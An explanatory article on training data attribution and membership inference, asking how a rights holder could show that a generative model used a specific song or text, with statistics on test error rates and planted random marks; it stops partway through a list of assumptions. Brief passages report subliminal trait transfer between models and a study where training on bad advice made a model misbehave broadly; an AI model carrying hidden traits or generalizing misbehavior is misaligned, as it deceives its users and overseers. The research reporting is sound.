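# Can training data attribution show what a model drew from specific examples?

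## What it means to say a model drew on an example

Training data attribution methods score each item in a model's training data by how much it contributed to a given output. An item can be a document, an image, a song or a passage from one of these. The best-known method, the influence function, comes from 1970s statistics, but most of the demand for it is recent. Generative models produce text, images and music after training on enormous collections of other people's work, and their outputs don't come with a list of sources.

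A chatbot that fetches a news article and summarizes it can link to the article, but what the underlying model learned in training comes with no link to its source. According to Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), such a link is hard to add afterwards because training sets are so large that the effect of one item on one output is difficult to isolate, and because the same material often appears in many places.

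### How a model learns from its training items

A generative model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into probabilities. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The dog barked at the", for example, a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). To produce text, a program picks a token, adds it to the input and repeats. The same prompt gives the same text every time if the program always picks the most probable token, but it can give many texts if the program picks at random in proportion to the probabilities.

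Many music generators work this way too. MusicGen and InspireMusic, the models that Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, predict tokens that stand for short stretches of sound. Other systems predict the notes of a score. (Others again start from noise and clean it up in steps, which makes the probability of a finished piece harder to compute.)

Because each token has a probability, a whole text or track has one as well. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

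$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_1)\times p(x_2\mid x_1)\times\cdots\times p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which every token has a probability of 90%. The whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%, and at 100 tokens this falls to 0.0027%. A long passage with a high probability is therefore unusual and worth explaining.

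Training is the process that sets the parameters. Software feeds a batch of training items to the model and measures how badly it predicted them. This measure is the loss. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a token at 90% adds 0.11 to the loss and a token at 1% adds 4.6. The software then computes the gradient of the loss, a list that gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. It moves all the parameters a small step the other way:

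$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Training then moves to the next batch and continues through the whole collection.

Every training item changes the parameters. But the items all change the same numbers, and the finished model holds no record of which item caused which change. Lemley and Cooper note that even the people who build these models typically do not know exactly what a model retains or where. In a weak sense, any output draws on every item in the training data, but someone who complains that a model drew on one particular song means more than that.

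### Four claims in one sentence

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) defines attribution broadly, as acknowledgment that the model used a work "in some way". That phrase covers at least four different claims.

Suppose a songwriter released a song in 2015. Years later somebody types a prompt into a music generator, and the track that comes out has the same melody in its chorus. The songwriter says that the model drew on the song. That could mean:

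1. Membership: the song was in the training data.
2. Resemblance: the track is like the song.
3. Reproduction: the model can play the song back, nearly note for note.
4. Dependence: the track would have come out differently if the song had not been in the training data.

In the most blatant cases, all four claims are true and nobody needs to separate them. For example, when Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated nearly the whole book. But they tested 14 models on 200 books, and most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Disputes over songs will often involve less clear cases, where some of the four claims are true and others are not.

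A generated track can resemble a song that was not in the model's training data. The melody may be a stock phrase, the songwriter and the model may both have taken it from an old folk tune, or the user may have hummed it into a generator that accepts audio. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) examines a crude version of this last case in language models. When a user supplies a passage and asks for it back, a capable model repeats it equally often whether or not the passage was in its training data, so the exact match is not evidence that the model was trained on it.

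Most items in a model's training set do not resemble a given output. A music generator may learn from tens of thousands of songs, but any one track it generates sounds like few of them. Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026) tested *AI-tribution*, a tool that shows users the training songs most similar to a generated track. They had to stage part of the experiment because music models do not produce near-copies often enough for every participant to come across one.

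Unlike resemblance, which is a claim about one track, reproduction is a claim about the model. The model might be able to play back the songwriter's verse on request even if the disputed track took nothing from it. Reproduction also doesn't settle whether the song was in the training data. A model cannot play back most of what it trained on, so a failed attempt is no evidence that the song was absent. A successful attempt doesn't prove that an exact copy was present, either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete word for word. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them.

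Much of that 40% can be explained by near-duplicates and shorter fragments that survived the deletion, and by sequences that were simply predictable, such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also deleted passages with partial overlaps, the share fell to about 1%. The result mostly shows that membership in the training data depends on what counts as the same item. Cooper and colleagues fix a tolerance in advance and treat anything within it as the same text. A songwriter has to make a similar choice. The training data might hold the 2015 recording, a live version, a fan's cover or a transcription of the chorus, and whether "the song was in the data" is true depends on which of these count.

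Dependence is the hardest of the four to see from outside. If the training data contained the song and twenty cover versions of it, removing the original might not change the track, even though the track has the song's melody. Liang and Lu (2026), two economists, build a theory around this possibility in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, counting an output as dependent on a work only if the model could not have generated it without that work. An output can therefore closely resemble a work without depending on it, if the model could have generated the same output from the rest of its training data.

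Conversely, a song can influence a generated track that sounds nothing like it. In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took a model that composes pop songs as sequences of notes, retrained it without various random subsets of its 28,000 training pieces, and recorded how the probability of each generated piece changed. Three software measures of musical likeness barely predicted these changes, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two gradient-based attribution methods reached 0.37 and 0.41, which is far better but still far from reliable for any single song. Likeness and estimated influence agreed on the few most influential pieces but disagreed further down the ranking. When Deng and colleagues removed pieces with low likeness but high influence scores, which they call "hidden influencers", the generated music became less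 probable.

Subliminal learning in language models is an odder example. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers instruct one model to be obsessed with cats and have it write out sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes starts to name cats as its favorite animal. According to the paper's title, the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a particular fine-tuning technique, so it may not be common. But it still shows that a model's output can depend on training examples that look nothing like it.

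Of the other three claims, dependence requires only membership, since an item can't be removed from a dataset that never contained it. This leaves out a kind of indirect influence that a songwriter might care about. Other musicians may have heard the song in 2015 and imitated its chorus, and their songs may have been in the training data. The song would then have shaped the track without being in the dataset itself.

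Forensic musicology, the expert comparison of songs for courts, has long used similar distinctions. Access, meaning the defendant's opportunity to know the earlier song, corresponds to membership, and similarity corresponds to resemblance. A defendant who claims independent creation is in effect denying dependence.

### What evidence bears on each claim

Judging whether the track resembles the song requires only the two pieces. Experts can compare them by ear or on paper, listeners can rate their similarity, and software can measure the distance between them. Finding the most similar item among millions also requires the training data, but the result still shows only resemblance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a method that retrieves the training items a model represents most similarly to its output, with the caveat "We do not claim training influence".

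Anyone with access to the training data can check whether it contains a given example. Without access, the alternative is membership inference, a statistical test that guesses whether the example was in the training data from how the model behaves on it. Some of these tests need token probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one that needs only the model's answers. The test gives the model the opening of a text, collects several continuations, and measures how much they overlap with the real one. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference generally cannot convince a doubter.

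Reproduction can sometimes be detected by giving the model the opening of the song and checking whether it continues it. But commercial products often filter their outputs, so the public may never see a passage that the weights encode. Token probabilities are a more sensitive test, because an examiner can compute the probability of the exact continuation in a single pass, without sampling. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared passages from books in the training data with passages from similar books outside it. Some passages with probabilities as low as $10^{-27}$, far too low to ever appear in sampling, still stood out from the unseen text, which is evidence of memorization.

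Dependence has a direct definition. Let $p_{\text{with}}$ be the probability of the track under the model as it stands, and $p_{\text{without}}$ its probability under a model that someone has retrained on the same data minus the song. The leave-one-out effect is

$$\log p_{\text{with}}(\text{track})-\log p_{\text{without}}(\text{track})$$

A positive value means that the song made the track more probable, and a negative value means that it made the track less probable. The size of the value shows how much the probability changed, whereas Liang and Lu's test determines only whether the track was possible without the song. Retraining a large model once per song is infeasible, so attribution methods such as influence functions estimate the effect from gradients, which requires access to the model's weights and the training items.

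How much of this access an outsider can get varies by model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that Stable Audio Open, a music generator, comes with weights and training code, while Suno, a commercial one, can only be queried. They tried training a stand-in model on the same data and computing the scores on it. This worked tolerably when the stand-in had the same type of architecture as the original, but failed otherwise. The method also requires the outsider to have the training data.

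| Claim | What bears on it | Least access that gives any evidence | Access that comes closest to settling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | The contents of the training data; the model's behavior on the song | Queries (weak), token probabilities (stronger) | The training data |
| Resemblance | Comparison of the song and the track | None: the two works are enough | The same, plus the training data to look for rival sources |
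| Reproduction | Whether the model continues the song from its opening more readily than comparable unseen songs | Queries | Token probabilities or weights, plus the training data to confirm membership |
| Dependence | The change in the track's probability when the song is absent | Weights and the song itself, for an estimate from gradients | The training data and the means to retrain |

### Who needs the answer

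Copyright lawsuits depend on different claims about what a model drew from a work. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI. Most challenge the training itself, so the plaintiffs need to prove membership, meaning that their work was in the training data. A growing number claim that outputs copy protected works, which requires evidence of resemblance. Reproduction matters most when the question is whether the model itself contains a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion.

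Rights holders who want payment tend to ask about dependence. In July 2026 SOCAN, a Canadian society that collects royalties for more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, announced a partnership with the start-up Musical AI. According to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026), the aim is to pay creators whenever their works measurably influence a generated track. Han and colleagues report that European author societies have asked for something similar, but what would establish such an influence is still unspecified. Developers of attribution methods can be more cautious than their prospective customers. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns that attribution scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation.

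Commentators disagree about which claim should matter in law. Liang and Lu would make dependence the test of infringement, because a model can imitate a style closely enough to compete with its originator without copying any protected expression. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues instead that copyright regulates the reproduction and distribution of protected expression, not latent influence inside a model. On that view, even a perfect measurement of the leave-one-out effect would not settle whether infringement occurred.

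Auditors want to know what a company put into its training data, which is again a question of membership. Safety researchers usually start from a behavior and look for its causes. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked which training examples contribute most to a given behavior in language models of up to 52 billion parameters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used gradient-based scores to find which examples make a model misbehave more broadly when it is trained on bad advice. Training on high-scoring examples raised the rate of misbehavior and training on low-scoring ones lowered it, but why those examples mattered remained unclear. Researchers can accept that uncertainty, because scores that pick out a useful batch of examples are good enough for the next experiment, and retraining will show if the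 scores are wrong.

The songwriter needs an answer about one song but usually has the least access of anyone, with only two recordings and a login to the generator. In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) expected that AI companies' unwillingness or inability to share their training data would be the main obstacle to public attribution tools, more than the computation required.

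## Testing whether an item was in the training data

If an expert working for the songwriter can't access the training data, they may have to rely on membership inference. Nearly all large experiments with this method have tested language models, so the best evidence concerns documents rather than songs. The same logic applies to any model that assigns probabilities to what it generates.

### The test and its error rate

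A membership test compares two hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that such a test cannot prove what a commercial model trained on, define the hypotheses with a thought experiment. A developer collects a dataset containing the disputed item $x$, then flips a coin just before training and deletes $x$ if the coin lands tails. Under the null hypothesis, $H_0$, the model trained on the dataset without $x$. Under the alternative, $H_1$, it trained on the full dataset.

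The tester computes a number $T$, the test statistic, from the model's behavior on $x$, and declares $x$ a member if $T$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The false-positive rate (FPR) and the true-positive rate (TPR) are then

$$\text{FPR}=\Pr\left[T>\tau\mid H_0\right],\qquad \text{TPR}=\Pr\left[T>\tau\mid H_1\right]$$

Both probabilities refer to repeated training runs. If the developer trained the model many times without $x$, the false-positive rate would be the share of those runs after which the test classified $x$ as a member. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so neither means much alone. Many papers instead report the AUC, which is the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member. But the AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones lenient enough to give a false-positive rate of 50%, so a test with a decent AUC can still identify almost no members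 at a strict threshold.

The simplest test statistic is the model's loss on the item, with a low loss taken as evidence that the item was in the training data. But some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. A chorus that repeats one line eight times will have a low loss under any competent model. The zlib score corrects for this by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, which is small for repetitive text. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, for example the bottom 20%, because unseen text usually contains a few very improbable tokens, and training on the text makes those tokens more probable.

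A stronger approach compares the model with a reference model, a similar model that trained without the item:

$$r(x)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\log p_{\text{model}}(x)-\log p_{\text{reference}}(x)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in $x$. An easy text is easy for both models, so the subtraction removes much of the difficulty. If the reference differs from the model only in the absence of $x$, then $r$ is the leave-one-out effect of $x$ on its own probability, per token. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models, some trained with $x$ and some without, and compares how often a loss like the observed one occurs in each group. (Researchers call these tests attacks because the field began with privacy. Someone who learns that a patient's record was in a hospital's training data has learned something about the patient.)

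### Why an outsider cannot measure the error rate

An expert who reports a positive test will have to say how often the test comes out positive when the developer never used the song. Zhang and colleagues argue that for a commercial model, nobody outside the company can know this false-positive rate. Measuring it requires models trained without the song, and outsiders know neither the rest of the training data nor the exact training procedure. Even if they knew both, retraining a large model many times would cost too much.

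Testers therefore estimate the false-positive rate by collecting items that the model cannot have seen, such as articles from after its training data ended, and counting how many the test flags. But the false-positive rate is how often the test would flag the disputed item across many models trained without it, and testers are instead counting flags across many items for one model. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, models trained without the disputed item give it a loss of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, depending on luck in training, and give every other unseen item a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag the disputed item half the time, but the false-positive rate estimated from the other unseen items would be zero.

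Controls from after the cutoff date also differ from older items in topic and style, since newer articles mention newer events. A test can score well by detecting these differences, even if the model trained on neither group. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) introduces a test for commercial models that return only text. The test repeatedly samples the next word at each point in a passage and measures how close the samples are in meaning to the real word. On older benchmarks with open models, it beat earlier text-only tests by an average of 15.7 points of AUC, on a scale of 100. But the paper's new benchmark for commercial models still separates members from non-members by date, taking members from Wikipedia events of 2015 and 2016 and non-members from 2025, so a high score there could reflect nearly a decade of change in subject matter.

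Taking both groups from around the cutoff date reduces the problem. One study that Zhang and colleagues discuss compared scientific preprints from the month before a model's cutoff with preprints from the month after, and simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. But this only helps with items from around that date, so it can't test a song from 2015. It also fails if the developer collected its preprints a year before the official cutoff, because then none of the supposed members was in the training data. Official cutoffs are also unreliable, because some developers acknowledge using later data.

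An author might instead use unpublished drafts as controls, since the model never saw them and they share the published text's subject and voice. Zhang and colleagues object that final versions differ systematically from drafts. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested how sensitive models are to such differences by changing single words in sentences from classic novels. Models assigned the original a higher probability than the edited version in more than 90% of cases. The gap was about the same whether the original occurred once in the training data or a hundred times, so it mostly reflected the novelist's better choice of word.

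The larger problem with drafts is that publishing a work changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have published *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. A model whose developers had removed every excerpt from the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version than to the Leo Osborne version, because it would have trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages. A songwriter's unreleased demos are flawed controls for the same reason. The released song may have spread into covers, lyric sites and imitations, while the demos stayed private.

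Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from random identifiers or watermarks that an owner plants before publication, and from long passages extracted from the model. They reject membership inference on ordinary data, including any future methods. They show that an outsider cannot bound the false-positive rate, but a test with an unknown error rate may still provide some evidence. Only someone who controls the training data can find out how much.

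### What the tests catch when researchers control the data

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, which an outsider would not have. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on random halves of large collections of web text, so every document was in the training data of some models and missing from others. The researchers then ran LiRA with 128 reference models. When the models went through their data once, with a typical ratio of data to parameters, the AUC peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the largest. Over ten passes through the same data, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

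For many individual documents in the training data, the test's chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, and the verdict could change with the order of the training data. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest membership scores, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of those 713 from the model with meaningful probability, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A high membership score is therefore poor evidence that a model can reproduce the item.

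Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a similar experiment on a model that people actually use. They chose OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and methods. The institute trained it on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a shorter stage called mid-training. The researchers repeated mid-training from the official starting point, with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced a small part of the data with their own documents.

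Banaei and colleagues assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly research papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict beforehand. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data, and the inserted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens. The institute's released model served as the reference model, with the same random seed and the same data apart from the inserted documents. This is close to the coin flip that Zhang and colleagues imagined, except that Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of documents at once.

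The main results come from 4,832 pairs whose inserted document appeared once. The researchers had searched the model's earlier training data and found no shared passage of 40 words or more. Training raised the inserted document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token more than its partner's, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so training clearly left a trace. But the difference varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than its average.

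This variation makes single documents hard to judge. With the twin as reference, the AUC was 0.767, but at a 1% false-positive rate the test identified only 3.8% of members. Banaei and colleagues raised that share with two refinements they had not planned in advance. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised it to 8.8%, and also setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 31.4%.

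Separate thresholds matter because training on some documents also makes similar documents more probable. Research papers made up about 90% of the inserted tokens, and even papers the model never saw gained 0.0421 per token. Inserting a paper added only another 0.0232. With a single threshold, the unseen papers determine the cutoff for all other documents. With separate thresholds and the plain score, the test detected 52% of StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of full research papers. The same effect would presumably make an unseen pop song from the 2010s more probable under a music generator trained on thousands of others from that decade.

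Outsiders don't have a twin to use as a reference. The institute's rerun with a different random seed was almost as good a reference as the twin, with an AUC of 0.745, so luck in training matters much less here than in Zhang and colleagues' extreme example. But an outsider would need the developer's data and recipe to build such a reference. The official checkpoint from before mid-training, which anyone can download, gave an AUC of 0.603. Without any reference, the AUC was 0.519 for the loss, 0.527 for Min-K%, and 0.566 for the best statistic.

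Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, got somewhat better results without a reference. They ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using members and non-members matched for wording and, where possible, for quality and date. The best tests, including the old and simple zlib score, averaged an AUC of 0.68. Part of the advantage over the KTH results may arise because Shi and colleagues, unlike Banaei and colleagues, did not match members and non-members for difficulty. The type of text also made a large difference. The more effective tests averaged 0.90 on one set of curated math problems and 0.50, equivalent to guessing, on one set of chat data.

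Shi and colleagues also repeated their tests with members picked at random instead of matched to the non-members. This changed the AUC of a single test by as much as 0.42, with some scores rising and others falling. On web pages about mathematics, the loss test's AUC rose by 0.29, while the zlib test's fell by 0.31. An expert who uses badly matched controls therefore can't assume they know whether the result is too high or too low.

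### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that an expert thinks, before testing, that there is a 10% chance that a document was in the training data. The expert runs the KTH test with its plain score and a single threshold, and the result is positive. Members produce a positive result 3.8% of the time and non-members 1% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 3.8. The prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives 3.8 to 9, or

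$$\frac{3.8}{3.8+9}\approx 30\%$$

Even if the test is positive, the document was probably not in the training data. The same calculation gives the following results for the other versions of the test.

| Score | Threshold | Members caught at 1% FPR | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One for all documents | 3.8% | 3.8 | 30% |
| Adjusted for noise | One for all documents | 8.8% | 8.8 | 49% |
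| Plain | One per type | 16.5% | 16.5 | 65% |
| Adjusted for noise | One per type | 31.4% | 31.4 | 78% |

The lower rows depend on enough unseen documents of the same type to set each threshold, and they average over document types that behave very differently. All four rows also assume a nearly perfect reference model.

A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily make a positive result more convincing. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the plain score identified 0.19% of members, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The noise-adjusted score identified 2.94%, for a ratio of about 29.

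The prior probability that a document is a member matters as much as the test. If only 0.2% of the candidate documents are members, fewer than 1% of those the plain test flags are members. If half are members, 79% of the flagged documents are. A song's fame and a developer's admission of wide scraping would justify a high prior, but most of the confidence that the song was in the training data would then come from those circumstances rather than the test.

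### Repeated copies and later training

These figures are for documents that the model saw once, but a song that someone would sue over probably exists in many copies. Banaei and colleagues inserted some research papers up to 32 times and found that the average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 6% of the papers with one copy, 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level.

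Nik Khah found a much weaker effect. A public index gives exactly how many times a sentence occurs in the pretraining data of OLMo 2 and of Pythia, another open family of models. For sentences from the middle of famous novels, the loss test had an AUC of 0.66 with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 with 10 to 99 and 0.57 with 100 to 999, so the test did not improve with more copies. The AUC reached 0.83 only for a dozen famous lines, such as the openings of novels, with a median of about 1,200 copies. When Nik Khah replaced the control sentences with ones in a different style, the test's AUC rose to 0.94.

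The two datasets contain different numbers of copies of the same sentence, so Nik Khah could also check whether the model trained on more copies predicted the sentence better. It did, but only barely, with a rank correlation of about -0.08 (-1 would be a perfect relation). The comparison doesn't work above a thousand copies, because such lines are famous enough to be common in both datasets. With these lines, as with a hit song, a model may predict the text well because it was trained on many copies or because famous lines have other things in common.

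The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Banaei and colleagues tested whole documents, often thousands of tokens long, against a nearly perfect reference model. Nik Khah tested sentences of 10 to 16 words, either without a reference model or with one from a different model family. An outsider with a few minutes of music and no closely matched reference model is closer to Nik Khah's situation.

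Later training also weakens an item's trace. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted during roughly the first sixth of mid-training had lost at least 79% of their initial effect by the end. Later documents lost less but started with a smaller effect, because the training steps shrink over the stage. As a result, early and late documents ended up about equally detectable. Developers then train a model further to follow instructions. When Banaei and colleagues applied the official version of this training, 89% of the average effect remained, but the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

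### Testing a whole collection

A music publisher can ask whether a model trained on its catalogue rather than on one song, which is a much easier question. Averaging over many items cancels much of the variation that makes single items hard to judge. In the KTH experiment the average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a tester needs about

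$$N=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{0.71}\right)^2\approx 12.3$$

pairs, or 13 after rounding up. The two numbers on top are the standard normal values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. With the different-seed reference, the requirement rises to 14 pairs, and with the downloadable checkpoint it rises to 87.

The calculation holds only if the controls are similar to the items being tested. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 research papers with StackExchange posts, none of which the model had seen, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection would not have helped, because a systematic difference between two kinds of documents doesn't average out. A publisher would need control songs of the same genre and period that the developer cannot have used. Unreleased songs are open to the objections that Zhang and colleagues raise against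 drafts.

Even sound evidence that a catalogue was used in training doesn't show whether a particular song was in the data. It does raise the probability that the song was included, because developers often collect material from a source in bulk.

### Near-copies

Membership tests normally assume that if an item is missing from the training data, anything very similar is missing too. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested this with news articles that several outlets had published in slightly different versions. They fine-tuned 128 models with 2.8 billion parameters and varied whether the exact article and its near-copies were in the data. Without near-copies, a LiRA test at a 1% false-positive rate had a likelihood ratio of about 62. When a near-copy was in the data but the exact article wasn't, the same test wrongly classified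 99.7% of the missing articles as members. The likelihood ratio fell to 1, which means that a positive result gave no information about whether the exact article was in the data.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves stronger traces than ordinary training, so the error rate may be lower with ordinary training. Still, the test failed in the same conditions where it otherwise worked best. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining did not solve the problem, because the looser copies that remained still caused false alarms. Paraphrases with little shared wording caused far fewer false alarms, so the test was mostly reacting to wording. Another paper, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), calls exact membership "a blurred target" because natural text contains so much repetition.

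Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests on image classifiers also flag unseen images that resemble a training image. The false-positive rate on these lookalikes could be thousands of times higher than over the whole dataset. A defendant could exploit this in court by showing a judge one lookalike after another that the test gets wrong. Rezaei and Liu compare this with firearm identification, where examiners match ammunition to the gun that fired it. Examiners made false matches 0.02% of the time in a study that always included the right gun among the candidates, and 1.5% of the time in a study without that guarantee.

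How much near-copies matter to the songwriter depends on where they came from. Covers and live versions all derive from the 2015 song, so it may be enough to show that the model trained on one of them. If the near-copies are recordings of an older folk tune that the songwriter also borrowed from, a positive result may come from those recordings and not from the song. Liu and colleagues recommend claiming only that the model trained on the original or one of its near-copies, which their tests detected reliably, with an AUC of 0.98. Rewording can cause false negatives. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that membership tests weaken when the training data contains a reworded version of the text.

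### Showing that an item was absent

A negative test result is very weak evidence that an item was not in the training data, so it would add little to a developer's defense. In the KTH experiment, the plain test with a single threshold missed 96.2% of members and correctly classified 99% of non-members. A negative result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, which lowers a 10% prior probability of membership to about 9.7%.

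Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, designed a test that looks for positive evidence of absence. It applies to a dataset of about 100 documents or more and requires token probabilities from the model. The tester scores every document with Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% that first standardizes each token's log-probability:

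$$z_t=\frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The document's score is the average of its lowest values.

Two models that have not been trained on a set of documents tend to rank them in a similar order, because the same documents are hard for both. Training on the documents disturbs the ranking. For a set of Wikipedia pages, the rank correlation between two Pythia models was 0.84 when neither had trained on the pages and 0.25 after one of them had. To judge a disputed model, the tester takes a reference model that predates the dataset and trains a copy of it on the disputed documents, while also training the copy to match the disputed model's probabilities. The copy approximates the disputed model as it would be if it had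 trained on the documents. If the disputed model's ranking is significantly closer to the original reference model's than to the copy's, this is evidence that the disputed model never trained on the dataset.

In Shetty and colleagues' tests, the method ruled out datasets that the model had not seen and did not wrongly rule out any that it had. But the model in their Wikipedia example had 6 billion tokens of extra training, which is a lot for a model with 410 million parameters. A single exposure that makes each token 2% more probable might barely change the ranking, and the test could then clear a developer who had used the data. The test also can't show whether a single song was in the training data.

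A developer could also try to show that the model might have turned out the same without the item. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, did this with training logs, which record each batch of data and the parameters that followed. They replaced every batch that contained the disputed image with another batch whose gradient was nearly the same. The altered log still passes verification when someone reruns its steps. The method worked for at least 98.8% of the images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs, although Kong and colleagues tried it only on small image classifiers. Such a log shows that the model could have come from other data, but not that it did. The method failed for unusual images, because no combination of other images had a similar enough effect on the model. If the same holds for music, a developer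 would find it harder to produce such a log for a highly original song than for a generic one.

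## Proving use by planted marks, verbatim output and records

The tests described so far require estimating how a model would behave if it had never trained on the item, which outsiders can't do reliably. An owner can avoid this problem by planting a random mark in a work before publishing it. If a work has no mark, a long word-for-word copy in the model's output can also show that the model trained on it, without that estimate. Sometimes the developer's own files show whether the work was used, so nobody has to test the model.

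### Marks chosen at random

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article it posts. An examiner later checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published identifier than to the identifiers the publisher could have drawn but didn't.

Let $X$ be the set of possible marks and $|X|$ the number of marks in it. The owner picks one mark, $x$, uniformly at random and publishes it. The examiner computes the model's loss on every mark in $X$ and ranks the marks from lowest loss to highest. The test is positive if $x$ is among the first $k$.

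Now suppose that the model did not train on $x$. The owner's draw then had no effect on the model, so the ranking would have been the same whichever mark the owner had drawn. At most $k$ marks can be among the first $k$, and $x$ is a random pick from the whole list. Therefore

$$\text{FPR}=\Pr\left[\text{rank}(x)\le k\mid H_0\right]\le\frac{k}{|X|}$$

This holds for any model the developer might have trained, so it also holds on average over all of them. Nobody has to know the training data or retrain anything.

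There are a billion nine-digit identifiers. If the published one has the lowest loss, the false-positive rate is at most one in a billion. For a false-positive rate of 1%, it only has to be among the 10 million with the lowest loss. The examiner doesn't have to score them all. If the published identifier has a lower loss than 999 others drawn at random, the false-positive rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

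The bound also holds when a training run by chance biases the model toward one identifier, because that bias matters only if the owner happened to draw that identifier.

The bound needs two assumptions:

1. The owner drew the mark at random from a set fixed in advance. Someone who searched for a string that the model already predicts well, and then claimed to have planted it, would get a positive result every time. In a dispute, the owner would therefore want dated proof of the draw.
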